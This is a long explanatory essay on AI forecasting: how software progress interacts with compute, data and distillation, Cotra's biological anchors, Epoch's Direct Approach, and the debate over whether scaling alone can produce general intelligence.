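### Software gains that need more compute

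If this is right, part of what researchers have counted as software progress happened only because compute grew. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then invented nothing for seven years but kept building larger models. If the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew tenfold with scale during that time, a study comparing new models with old LSTMs would find software progress of almost 40% a year.

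The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so growth against that baseline is zero.

Statistical studies could in principle separate the two effects by comparing models that used equal compute in different years, but compute and methods have improved together so consistently that the data aren't enough to do this. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues assumed that gains don't depend on scale.

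*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two formulas to show why this matters. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is software quality and T is training compute, so better software helps even if compute never grows. In an extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T, so better software helps only until A reaches T. After that, progress stops unless compute rises too, which would limit how far AI systems could improve themselves by research alone.

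The evidence suggests that the truth is somewhere between the two. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved about 20-fold in a decade for someone who still trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, while hardware improved 32-fold. They estimate that methods improved 3,360-fold at the 2023 frontier. On a log scale, a little over a third of that frontier gain was available without more compute, and the rest required larger training runs.

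The share that depends on compute could be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a fixed 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that both found the gain grows with scale. Their estimates of its size differ, with one finding 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Better data

The reconstruction leaves out data, apart from the rough literature estimate of 3×. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks most of the improvement came from data. Early language models trained on barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite their data heavily, pay experts to produce more, and generate text aimed at the skills they want models to learn. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, which suggests that it makes a substantial difference.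 Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were starting to contribute more again, through reinforcement learning, new forms of attention and a new optimiser called Muon.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 dataset came from a scrape of the whole web, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out text that improves a model. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data had the same effect as using 12.0× as much compute, and the newer model recipe had the same effect as using 3.7× as much.

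Patel and Han concluded that the gains from data and from the recipe are mostly independent, but their own totals suggest more overlap. Independent gains would multiply to 44× over six years, but changing the data and the recipe together improved efficiency by only 15× (1.57× a year). Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they combined their improvements.

The 12× figure may not carry over to frontier models. A small model can absorb only a little text, so the quality of that text matters a lot. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering would leave it short of data. Forethought cites a study in which filtering became less useful as compute grew, until no filtering worked best. Gundlach and colleagues cite another study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

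The experiment also undervalues model research, as Patel and Han acknowledge. Much of that research made large runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting the work into memory. Such improvements save no compute in small runs, which would have worked without them.

### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. By the usual accounting, that counts as a software gain of more than 30×.

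The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. If a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model and 3 × 10²³ to train a small copy, the copy looks very efficient, but nobody could have made it without the first run. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities without necessarily bringing new ones closer, which is one reason to expect catch-up estimates like Scher's to be higher than the rate at the frontier. Distillation can't explain all of the measured progress, since Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still got 6× a year.

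Text that a large model generates for training raises the same accounting problem. It can still help improve frontier models if a developer uses a lot of compute to produce good solutions, checks them, and trains the next model on the correct ones. Some of the apparent gain from better data then comes from compute that the developer used before the final training run.

### Progress with little growth in training compute

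Scale-dependent methods need larger training runs to produce larger gains, so they can't explain improvement when training compute stays the same. OpenAI's models improved a lot in 2025, even though GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 in February and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August.

With the average value of k from the Llama families, compute alone would have had to rise about 28-fold to produce that improvement. The estimate ranges from 16-fold to more than 100-fold depending on the family. Some of the improvement comes from GPT-5's greater use of inference compute rather than from more efficient training, but it is still large for half a year without a larger training run.

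Ho estimated that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some benchmarks. Ho thinks better data explains gains like this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. For reasoning models, "data" includes the problems and automatic checks that developers use in reinforcement learning.

Earlier growth in compute may still have been necessary. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, so Forethought considers it likely that the method works poorly or not at all below a certain scale. Nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with model size, but the same training might have achieved almost nothing on GPT-2. On this view, a decade of larger pretraining runs made models capable enough for reinforcement learning to work, and developers could then improve them without making the next run bigger.

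### Dividing the credit

The simplest way to divide past progress between compute and software is to compare how fast each grew on a log scale. With training compute growing 5× a year, the software share would be:

| Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Software share of that growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 30% |
| 3× | 15× | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 59% |
| 50× | 250× | 71% |

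Ho and colleagues' capability scores lead to a similar estimate. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.30 of that, or 54%, would have happened with compute held fixed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a cautious figure of 10× a year for effective compute, with about 4× from physical compute.

The uncertainty compounds over several years. Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Software progress of 3× a year would have multiplied that by about 500 over the same 5.7 years, and 10× a year would have multiplied it by about 500,000. Effective compute has therefore grown about 5-million-fold or 5-billion-fold, depending on which of the two credible estimates is right.

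This division also treats compute and software as separate sources of progress. For 2012 to 2023, the 2024 study implies about seven orders of magnitude from compute and a little over four from software, which makes software's share 38%. If only about a third of the software gain was available at small scale, as the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues suggests, software alone accounts for about 14% of the total, compute alone accounts for 62%, and the remaining 24% required both the new methods and the larger runs.

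Those percentages have all the weaknesses of the extrapolation, and they describe a period that ended before reasoning models. Since then, the share of progress that developers could get without larger final training runs has probably been higher, at least in 2025. It is hard to say how much higher, because companies publish very little about the compute they use for post-training or generating data.

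## Estimates of the compute general intelligence would take

The growth of effective compute can help researchers predict when general intelligence might arrive only if they have an estimate of how much compute it would take. Nobody can measure that amount before such a system exists, so researchers have inferred it from the human brain or from scaling laws. Their estimates range from about 10²⁴ to more than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

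### Counting the brain's operations

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's processing speed. He started from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood best. He estimated that about 10⁹ calculations per second would be enough to replace it if it only detects edges and motion, and scaled this up to 10¹³ for the whole brain. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky discusses the failed prediction in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021).

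Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, revisited the question for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. His main method counts the signals (spikes) that arrive at synapses, the connections between neurons:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike ≈ 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Carlsmith thought this range probably also covers learning and the brain's slower chemical signals.

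Carlsmith compared this estimate with others based on machine vision. One image classifier needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise ten images a second, and matching that speed would take the classifier 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. If fully human accuracy takes 100 times as much compute, and the task uses 0.01–0.1% of the brain, then matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Carlsmith called these inputs "very made-up". Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output are higher, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

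Overall, he judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what would be enough, and better software might need much less.

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so on Carlsmith's central estimate a single chip now matches the brain's raw speed. Matching that speed doesn't make the chip intelligent, and the comparison leaves out the compute needed to train a human-level system. Moravec's forecast also covered only the compute needed to run one.

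### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, also written at Open Philanthropy, estimated the training compute. TAI is transformative AI, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train one with the methods of 2020. She used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right:

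| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

**Lifetime.** A child's brain learns to be an adult's in about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years:

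10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

If a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime, GPT-3's training used about a third as much compute and Grok 4's about 500 times as much. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. Grok 4 still couldn't do nearly all the cognitive work of a skilled human, so either current training uses compute much less efficiently than a child does, or children inherit a great deal from evolution.

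Cotra expected something like this and multiplied the figure by 1,000, because GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading and human inventions tend to take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. She then gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since some company would probably have done a cheap run if one were enough. This raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

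**Neural network.** These three anchors start from the size of the finished model. Cotra assumed it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the brain's speed, because engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's. By the standards of existing networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training compute is then

FLOP per second of experience × horizon in seconds × number of data points

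The number of data points grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For predicting text it can be a single word, but for running a company it might be years. Cotra's short range runs from one second to 17 minutes, her medium range to about 12 days, and her long range to 32 years. The middle of the medium range is about nine hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, so its median corresponds to roughly 10¹⁴ data points:

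10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon. It would be long if transformative work depends on learning new skills over months, an ability that evolution could test only over whole lifetimes, but shorter if skills learned on brief tasks carry over to long ones. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota, for example, learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around 20 minutes.

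**Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. Evolution searched among genomes, which are compact codes for growing large brains, rather than among all possible brains. If researchers could do the same, they would need only about 750 million parameters, though each would have to be tested over years of experience. Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a system soon. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, and the same reasoning implied that a model able to learn new games at a mouse-like scale would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, but nobody had made one.

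**Evolution.** The last anchor is the computation done by every animal brain since the first neurons. Most of these animals were tiny, so Cotra assumed 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with the 10⁴ FLOP per second of a nematode worm. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that makes 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought a training run this large would very probably be enough. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, was far more capable than the first jellyfish, yet training it took less compute than this estimate assigns to one second of evolution.

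### From a requirement to 2050

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford each run. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, each up to a limit. The budget for the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of the largest country's GDP.

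A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor suggests that the training run would become affordable around 2045. By then the compute requirement would have halved ten times, once every 2.5 years, falling about a thousandfold to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. A dollar would buy about 10²⁰ FLOP. If the US economy grew 3% a year, 1% of GDP would be about $440 billion, enough to buy 4.4 × 10³¹ FLOP. Runs based on the cheaper anchors would become affordable sooner, and those based on the most expensive ones may not become affordable this century.

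Combining all the anchors, Cotra estimated a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a 78% chance by 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her alternative medians as 2040 under aggressive assumptions and 2090 under conservative ones.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed replacing the biological comparisons with scaling laws. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses their framework to bound the compute a transformative model would need. The premise is that a model could do the intellectual work of writing scientific papers if nobody could tell its papers from a human expert's.

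Scaling laws are relevant because reducible loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the real distribution of human text. An ideal judge reading human text gains that much evidence per token, on average, that the model didn't write it. Starting from even odds, the judge needs about 4.6 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 99) to be 99% sure:

tokens the judge needs ≈ 4.6 / reducible loss

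As an illustration, the corrected Chinchilla coefficients give a reducible loss of 0.14 for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so an ideal judge needs about 33 tokens to tell the model's text from human text. To go undetected for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a paper, a model would need a reducible loss of 0.00046, which takes about 10³⁸ FLOP. If human judges, who are worse than ideal ones, need ten times as much text, the requirement drops to about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

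The estimate depends heavily on these choices, because each tenfold change in the length of text changes the compute required by a factor of about 400,000. Even the lower figure is more than 100,000 times Grok 4's training compute, and the formula implies a need for almost 90 times the estimated stock of public text.

The bound may also be far too high. Under the same formula, an ideal judge would recognise a model trained with Grok 4's compute within about 100 tokens, yet models can do useful expert work without writing exactly as people do. On the other hand, imitating papers might not be enough to do research, because a low average loss could hide rare mistakes that ruin a long project, and published papers leave out most of the failed attempts behind them.

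*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that, with its default inputs, the Direct Approach model gave a median arrival year of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance of it by 2050. The defaults extrapolate past trends and don't represent the overall view of Epoch AI's staff.

### How long it would take to reach an anchor

The time to reach a given amount of compute depends on the ratio between it and today's largest run:

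years = log(requirement / current compute) / log(growth per year)

Cotra's medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 60 million times the compute used to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If training compute grows 2.5× a year, training runs would reach that anchor in 19.5 years, in early 2045. It would take 11.1 years at 5× a year and 7.8 years at 10×. At 5× a year, training runs would reach the short-horizon anchor about 6 years after Grok 4 and the evolution anchor, which is ten orders of magnitude higher, about 14 years after that.

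But this calculation compares unlike quantities. Cotra's anchors are for 2020 methods, and xAI trained Grok 4 with five years of further improvements. The comparison needs Grok 4's effective compute, measured from 2020. The 2024 estimate of software progress was 3× a year, and the more recent judgement from Epoch AI's Anson Ho was 10×:

| | Software progress of 3× a year | Software progress of 10× a year |
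|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's compute in 2020 terms | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Remaining gap to the medium-horizon anchor | 250,000× | 600× |
| Growth in effective compute, with physical compute growing 5× a year | 15× a year | 50× a year |
| Time from July 2025 | 4.6 years | 1.6 years |

The adjustment moves the date from 2036 to early 2030 or early 2027. If effective compute grows only 10× a year, the cautious rate in *From AGI to ASI*, the wait is 5.4 years, starting from the lower estimate of Grok 4's effective compute.

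If the faster rate is right, Grok 4 is above the short-horizon anchor, and that anchor's median was too low. The figures are uncertain because researchers measured software progress on existing tests, and no one knows whether it applies equally to the abilities that models still lack. Much of the measured gain also depends on scale, so 2020 methods might not reach Grok 4's level with any realistic amount of compute.

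### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes at length in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). The brain runs on about 20 watts, he argued, but nobody concludes that general intelligence will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People reject that comparison because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that not knowing the details is no reason to expect the totals to match.

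Yudkowsky also objected to treating better methods as a steady reduction in the compute needed. Cotra's rate implied that researchers had become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a team using 2006 methods could have matched the AI of 2021 with 50 times as much compute. He found this absurd. He expected general intelligence to come from a different kind of method, and probably sooner than Cotra's model predicted.

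Several replies accepted that old methods can't simply be scaled up. Mark Xu argued that every algorithm has a range in which more compute helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. Paul Christiano gave computer chess as an example. Modern software would have won the 1995 world championship with about 50 times less compute, and modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But no affordable amount of hardware would have brought 1995 software up to the 2015 standard. On this view, compute can account for most of the progress even though new methods are necessary. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that one smooth relationship between compute and performance would hold across such different algorithms.

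Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model could limit the plausible dates without identifying the right one. Training one enormous model with known methods is a brute-force route, so if it becomes affordable by some date, a cleverer route might well work earlier. Cotra thought the model gave too little probability to AI arriving by late dates, because researchers would have found other routes by then. She thought it gave too much to early dates, because unexpected obstacles could get in the way.

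Yudkowsky is right that the brain can't give a precise requirement, because the anchors span 13 orders of magnitude even before counting the uncertainty around each one. The bounding argument still holds, but only if known methods keep improving with scale all the way to the anchor. If they stop improving before then because they lack some ability, there is no date by which brute force would produce general intelligence.

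### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander traced most of the error in Cotra's model to its estimate of software progress. Cotra assumed about 1.3× a year, while Alexander's figure, from Epoch AI, is 3×. Cotra also left out the growing length of training runs, but her assumptions about spending and the price of compute were close. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year, and it actually grew about 10.7×.

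Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was OpenAI's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, or improved about 1.7× a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative task because it would be harder to optimise for than a fixed benchmark, and she said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Over ten years, progress of 1.3× a year cuts the compute needed by a factor of 14, while 3× a year cuts it by a factor of 59,000.

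The medium-horizon anchor is about 10¹¹ times GPT-3's training compute. At a constant growth rate of 3.6× a year, training compute would reach the anchor in about 20 years, by 2040. At 10.7× a year, it would take under 11 years, until 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2040 partly because she expected growth to slow.

Others had already revised the forecast in this direction. In 2022, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to include the possibility of AI speeding up AI research, and got 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. Alexander also found that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

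The corrected date agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but this doesn't independently confirm the anchors, because the compute requirement remains untested and the 3× figure has a wide range of error. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra for using single values for rates that should have been ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

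Alexander also thinks the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't generally intelligent. This confuses the length of the task a finished model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience behind each training signal. A model trained mostly to predict the next token can now complete tasks that take people hours, which is some evidence that short-horizon training carries over to longer work. Reinforcement learning has since lengthened the training horizon. An attempt of 12,000 tokens with one reward at the end is about 45 minutes of text at human reading speed, which falls in Cotra's medium range.

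### From FLOP thresholds to capability trends

By 2025 and 2026, many forecasters were extrapolating what AI systems could do instead of waiting for compute to reach a threshold. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, model the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. The AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would start to improve itself in earnest at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. Alexander put the best systems' horizon at almost one day in early 2026. Going from an eight-hour day to between three weeks and three months of full-time work takes four to six doublings.

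Researchers can measure a time horizon with every new model, whereas a FLOP requirement stays hypothetical until someone meets it. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching for AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or that automates more than half of AI research. They found that forecasts based on compute and those from prediction markets now centre on the 2030s. The surveyed researchers' median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence is later, but it had moved 13 years closer in one year.

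Forecasters who extend the trend still have to judge which horizon counts as general intelligence, much as Cotra had to choose an anchor. Alexander cautions that a few weeks of real work may correspond to a very different number on METR's chart. Forecasters also have to assume how fast compute will grow, because compute is one of the causes of the trend.

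## Whether more compute would be enough

Forecasts based on a compute requirement assume that known methods will keep improving until training runs reach that requirement. Many researchers doubt this, for different reasons. Some think more compute won't be enough, because today's methods lack something that scale can't supply. Others think much more compute isn't necessary, because better methods could reach general intelligence with what companies already have. These views are often confused, but a person can hold one without the other. For example, someone might think that general intelligence needs a new method and that this method will itself need enormous training runs.

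Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks more compute would help but doubts that it would be enough. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, though he said that much more compute helps anyone who wants to build the best system. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). In July 2026, SSI received an investment from Nvidia that should increase its computing capacity tenfold within a year, according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider.

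### The case for scale

GPT-3 convinced many people that scale was enough. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argued that neural networks would keep gaining new abilities as they were trained with more data and compute, and was surprised that such a large model had not shown diminishing returns. The improvement was also visible outside test scores. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, GPT-3's text was clearly better than GPT-2's and showed signs of concepts the smaller model lacked.

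Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made an older argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that over decades of work on problems such as chess and speech recognition, general methods that improve with more compute, mainly search and learning, repeatedly outperformed programs with human knowledge built in. His claim is about which kinds of method work best. It doesn't imply that any particular one, such as predicting text, leads to general intelligence, though people often cite the essay as a case for bigger language models.

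Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* sets out the reasoning and its weak point. Learning can be seen as a search through possible models of the world, and planning as a search through possible futures, so more compute means more search and more intelligence. In theory, some exhaustive search methods would become arbitrarily intelligent with enough compute. In practice the amounts are absurd. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a long game about 80 turns, so searching every line of play would mean examining

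35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²³ lines

The evolution anchor, the largest of Cotra's estimates, is only 10⁴¹ FLOP. Strong chess programs examine a tiny fraction of the possible lines because they have good ways of judging which ones matter. Such shortcuts save compute, but if a method's built-in assumptions rule out the right answer, adding compute won't help.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put the case for scale as a formula, which Notes from the Circus quotes from his essay "Three Observations":

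intelligence ≈ log(resources used to train and run the model)

On this formula, another 10,000-fold jump would add as much intelligence as the last one did. Whether that is enough depends on how far away general intelligence is. In "Situational Awareness" (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and extrapolated from that progress to general intelligence by 2027.

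In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist made a more careful version of the case in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He attributes progress over several years mainly to growing compute, and sees new algorithms as discoveries made along the way. He expects jumps in capability over the next few years at least as large as the recent ones. He also thinks an AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability.

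Pachocki bases the forecast partly on internal results that outsiders can't check. His account of how algorithms developed is also hard to separate from OpenAI's own choices. Around 2017, the company decided to concentrate on a few directions that scaled well, so it's not surprising that the algorithms it found benefit from scale.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Altman's formula and Aschenbrenner's line both assume that intelligence is a quantity. Notes from the Circus argues that nobody has shown this, drawing on the psychologist Joel Michell, who pointed out in 1997 that amounts of a true quantity must add together, as lengths do. An IQ score only ranks a person relative to others, so someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while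 diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

If a scale only ranks models, its scores can be squared without changing the ranking. But squaring them turns a straight trend line into a curve, which changes the forecast even though the models are the same. A formal definition of intelligence doesn't fully solve this problem. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a machine's intelligence as its expected performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. But in 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that the ranking depends on which formal computer is used to judge simplicity, and there is no principled way to choose one.

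This is a good objection to extending a line through school grades. It is weaker against forecasts of something measurable, such as loss or the length of task a model can complete, although the forecaster still has to say what value would amount to general intelligence. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) divides the scaling hypothesis along similar lines. The weak version, that errors fall as a power law of compute, can be tested, but the strong version, that new abilities emerge as errors fall, can't be, because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when.

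The meaning of "scaling" has also changed. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren Millidge (2026) points out that clear scaling laws exist only for loss on a fixed mix of data, while what developers scale up has kept changing. In 2020 it was mostly model size, and since then it has also included data, reinforcement learning and inference. A prediction that "scaling will continue to work" is therefore hard to prove wrong, because each new method that uses a lot of compute can count as scaling.

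### The case that something is missing

Sutskever mainly argues that models generalise much worse than people do. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. He also describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He suspects this is partly because companies design reinforcement learning around the tests they want to do well on, which raises scores more than usefulness.

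Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argued in 2022 that scaling might not improve performance at all on some important tasks, such as understanding what a speaker implies without saying it. He also cited a draft calculation that mastering BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, by scaling alone would take more than a quarter of a year's US electricity consumption. Models have since reached near-perfect scores on many of its hardest tasks. Grok 4's entire training run used about 310 gigawatt-hours, roughly 0.03% of the electricity the US uses in a quarter of a year. The calculation was wrong mainly because it assumed that methods would stay the same. This supports Marcus's doubts about scaling an unchanged method, but it also shows that one can infer little from such doubts about what the field will achieve.

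The computer scientist Sara Hooker questions the link between compute and performance. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) asks whether bigger is always better, and her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the link is uncertain and changing fast. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) repeats two of her examples: Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model beats the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, and the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

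The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in size. Llama 3's small model trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion:

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Falcon was over 20 times as big as Meta's small model but used only about five times as much compute. That is still a large saving, and it supports Hooker's view that compute alone is a poor guide to ability. But extra compute can help, since Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, trained with similar methods and about 50 times the compute, is much better than the small one.

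Many researchers doubt that more compute would be enough. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question covered only whether scaling is sufficient, so a respondent who thought general intelligence needed both a new method and 1,000 times more compute would have given the same answer. It also left "current AI approaches" undefined. But different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when general intelligence will arrive.

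### Extending the paradigm or replacing it

*From AGI to ASI* describes "current approaches" more precisely. Developers pretrain a large Transformer on human-made data, post-train it and then freeze its parameters, using longer reasoning and tools to improve its answers. The report describes a fairly broad consensus that this isn't enough for general intelligence, and distinguishes two kinds of remedy.

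An evolution of the paradigm adds to existing methods, for example through much longer memory, learning after release, or better decisions in environments that respond to the model's actions. Large research communities are already working on these with frontier models, and the report's forecast is that general intelligence will need some of them. A paradigm shift would replace the foundations, for instance with a completely new architecture or way of training. Such shifts are nearly impossible to predict, but according to the report they are likely mainly if the present approach reaches a limit.

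This distinction narrows much of the dispute. People who said in 2020 that a larger GPT-3 would never be enough can cite the same models as people who said that large neural networks would keep improving, because the models did improve, but developers had to add reinforcement learning. According to the report, by 2026 training after pretraining had begun to use as much compute as pretraining or more, so developers were already scaling a quite different method.

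It is unclear whether more compute can add the abilities that models still lack. The report lists problems that might need a bigger change to fix, including confident false statements, vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in text, and poor judgement about risk. Newer models do better on all of these, but the improvement may not continue.

### Learning from few examples

Dwarkesh estimates that a frontier model trains on at least 50,000 times as many words as a person hears or reads by adulthood. Yann LeCun, another critic of language models, points out that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours.

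Sutskever told Patel that driving is a weak example, because evolution may already have given people excellent vision and movement. He finds mathematics and programming more telling. They are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so people probably have a better way of learning in general. He also allows that neurons may do more computation than scientists think, in which case part of the human advantage would come from compute.

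The puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 test quick learning directly, because players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

That is strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't handle unfamiliar problems. The models still need trillions of tokens of training first, but we judge skilled workers by how quickly they pick up a new task, and by that measure the models improved greatly in eight months. The 30-point difference between the setups shows that some of the ability depends on the software around the model. Developers also had eight months to prepare for this type of game.

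The result can't show how much of the improvement came from compute, because the score reflects both the large pretraining runs that OpenAI resumed and the better methods it developed over the same months.

Models can also fail on problems that people find trivial. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a question that spread in February 2026 about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Of 53 models tested, 42 chose walking, overlooking that the car has to get there too. The same article reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Although these results are from older models, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how fast such gaps can close, they show that a model with a high average score can still have odd weaknesses.

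### Learning on the job

A new employee becomes more useful over months, but a model's parameters stay the same after release. Whatever it learns from a document or a conversation is lost when the session ends unless software saves it as notes. Sutskever thinks the ability to keep learning, called continual learning, matters more than knowing everything in advance. He says a person isn't a general intelligence by the usual definitions, because people lack most knowledge and learn what a job requires. He imagines an AI like a very capable 15-year-old that could be sent to learn any profession. In 2025, he expected AI that learns as well as people do to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

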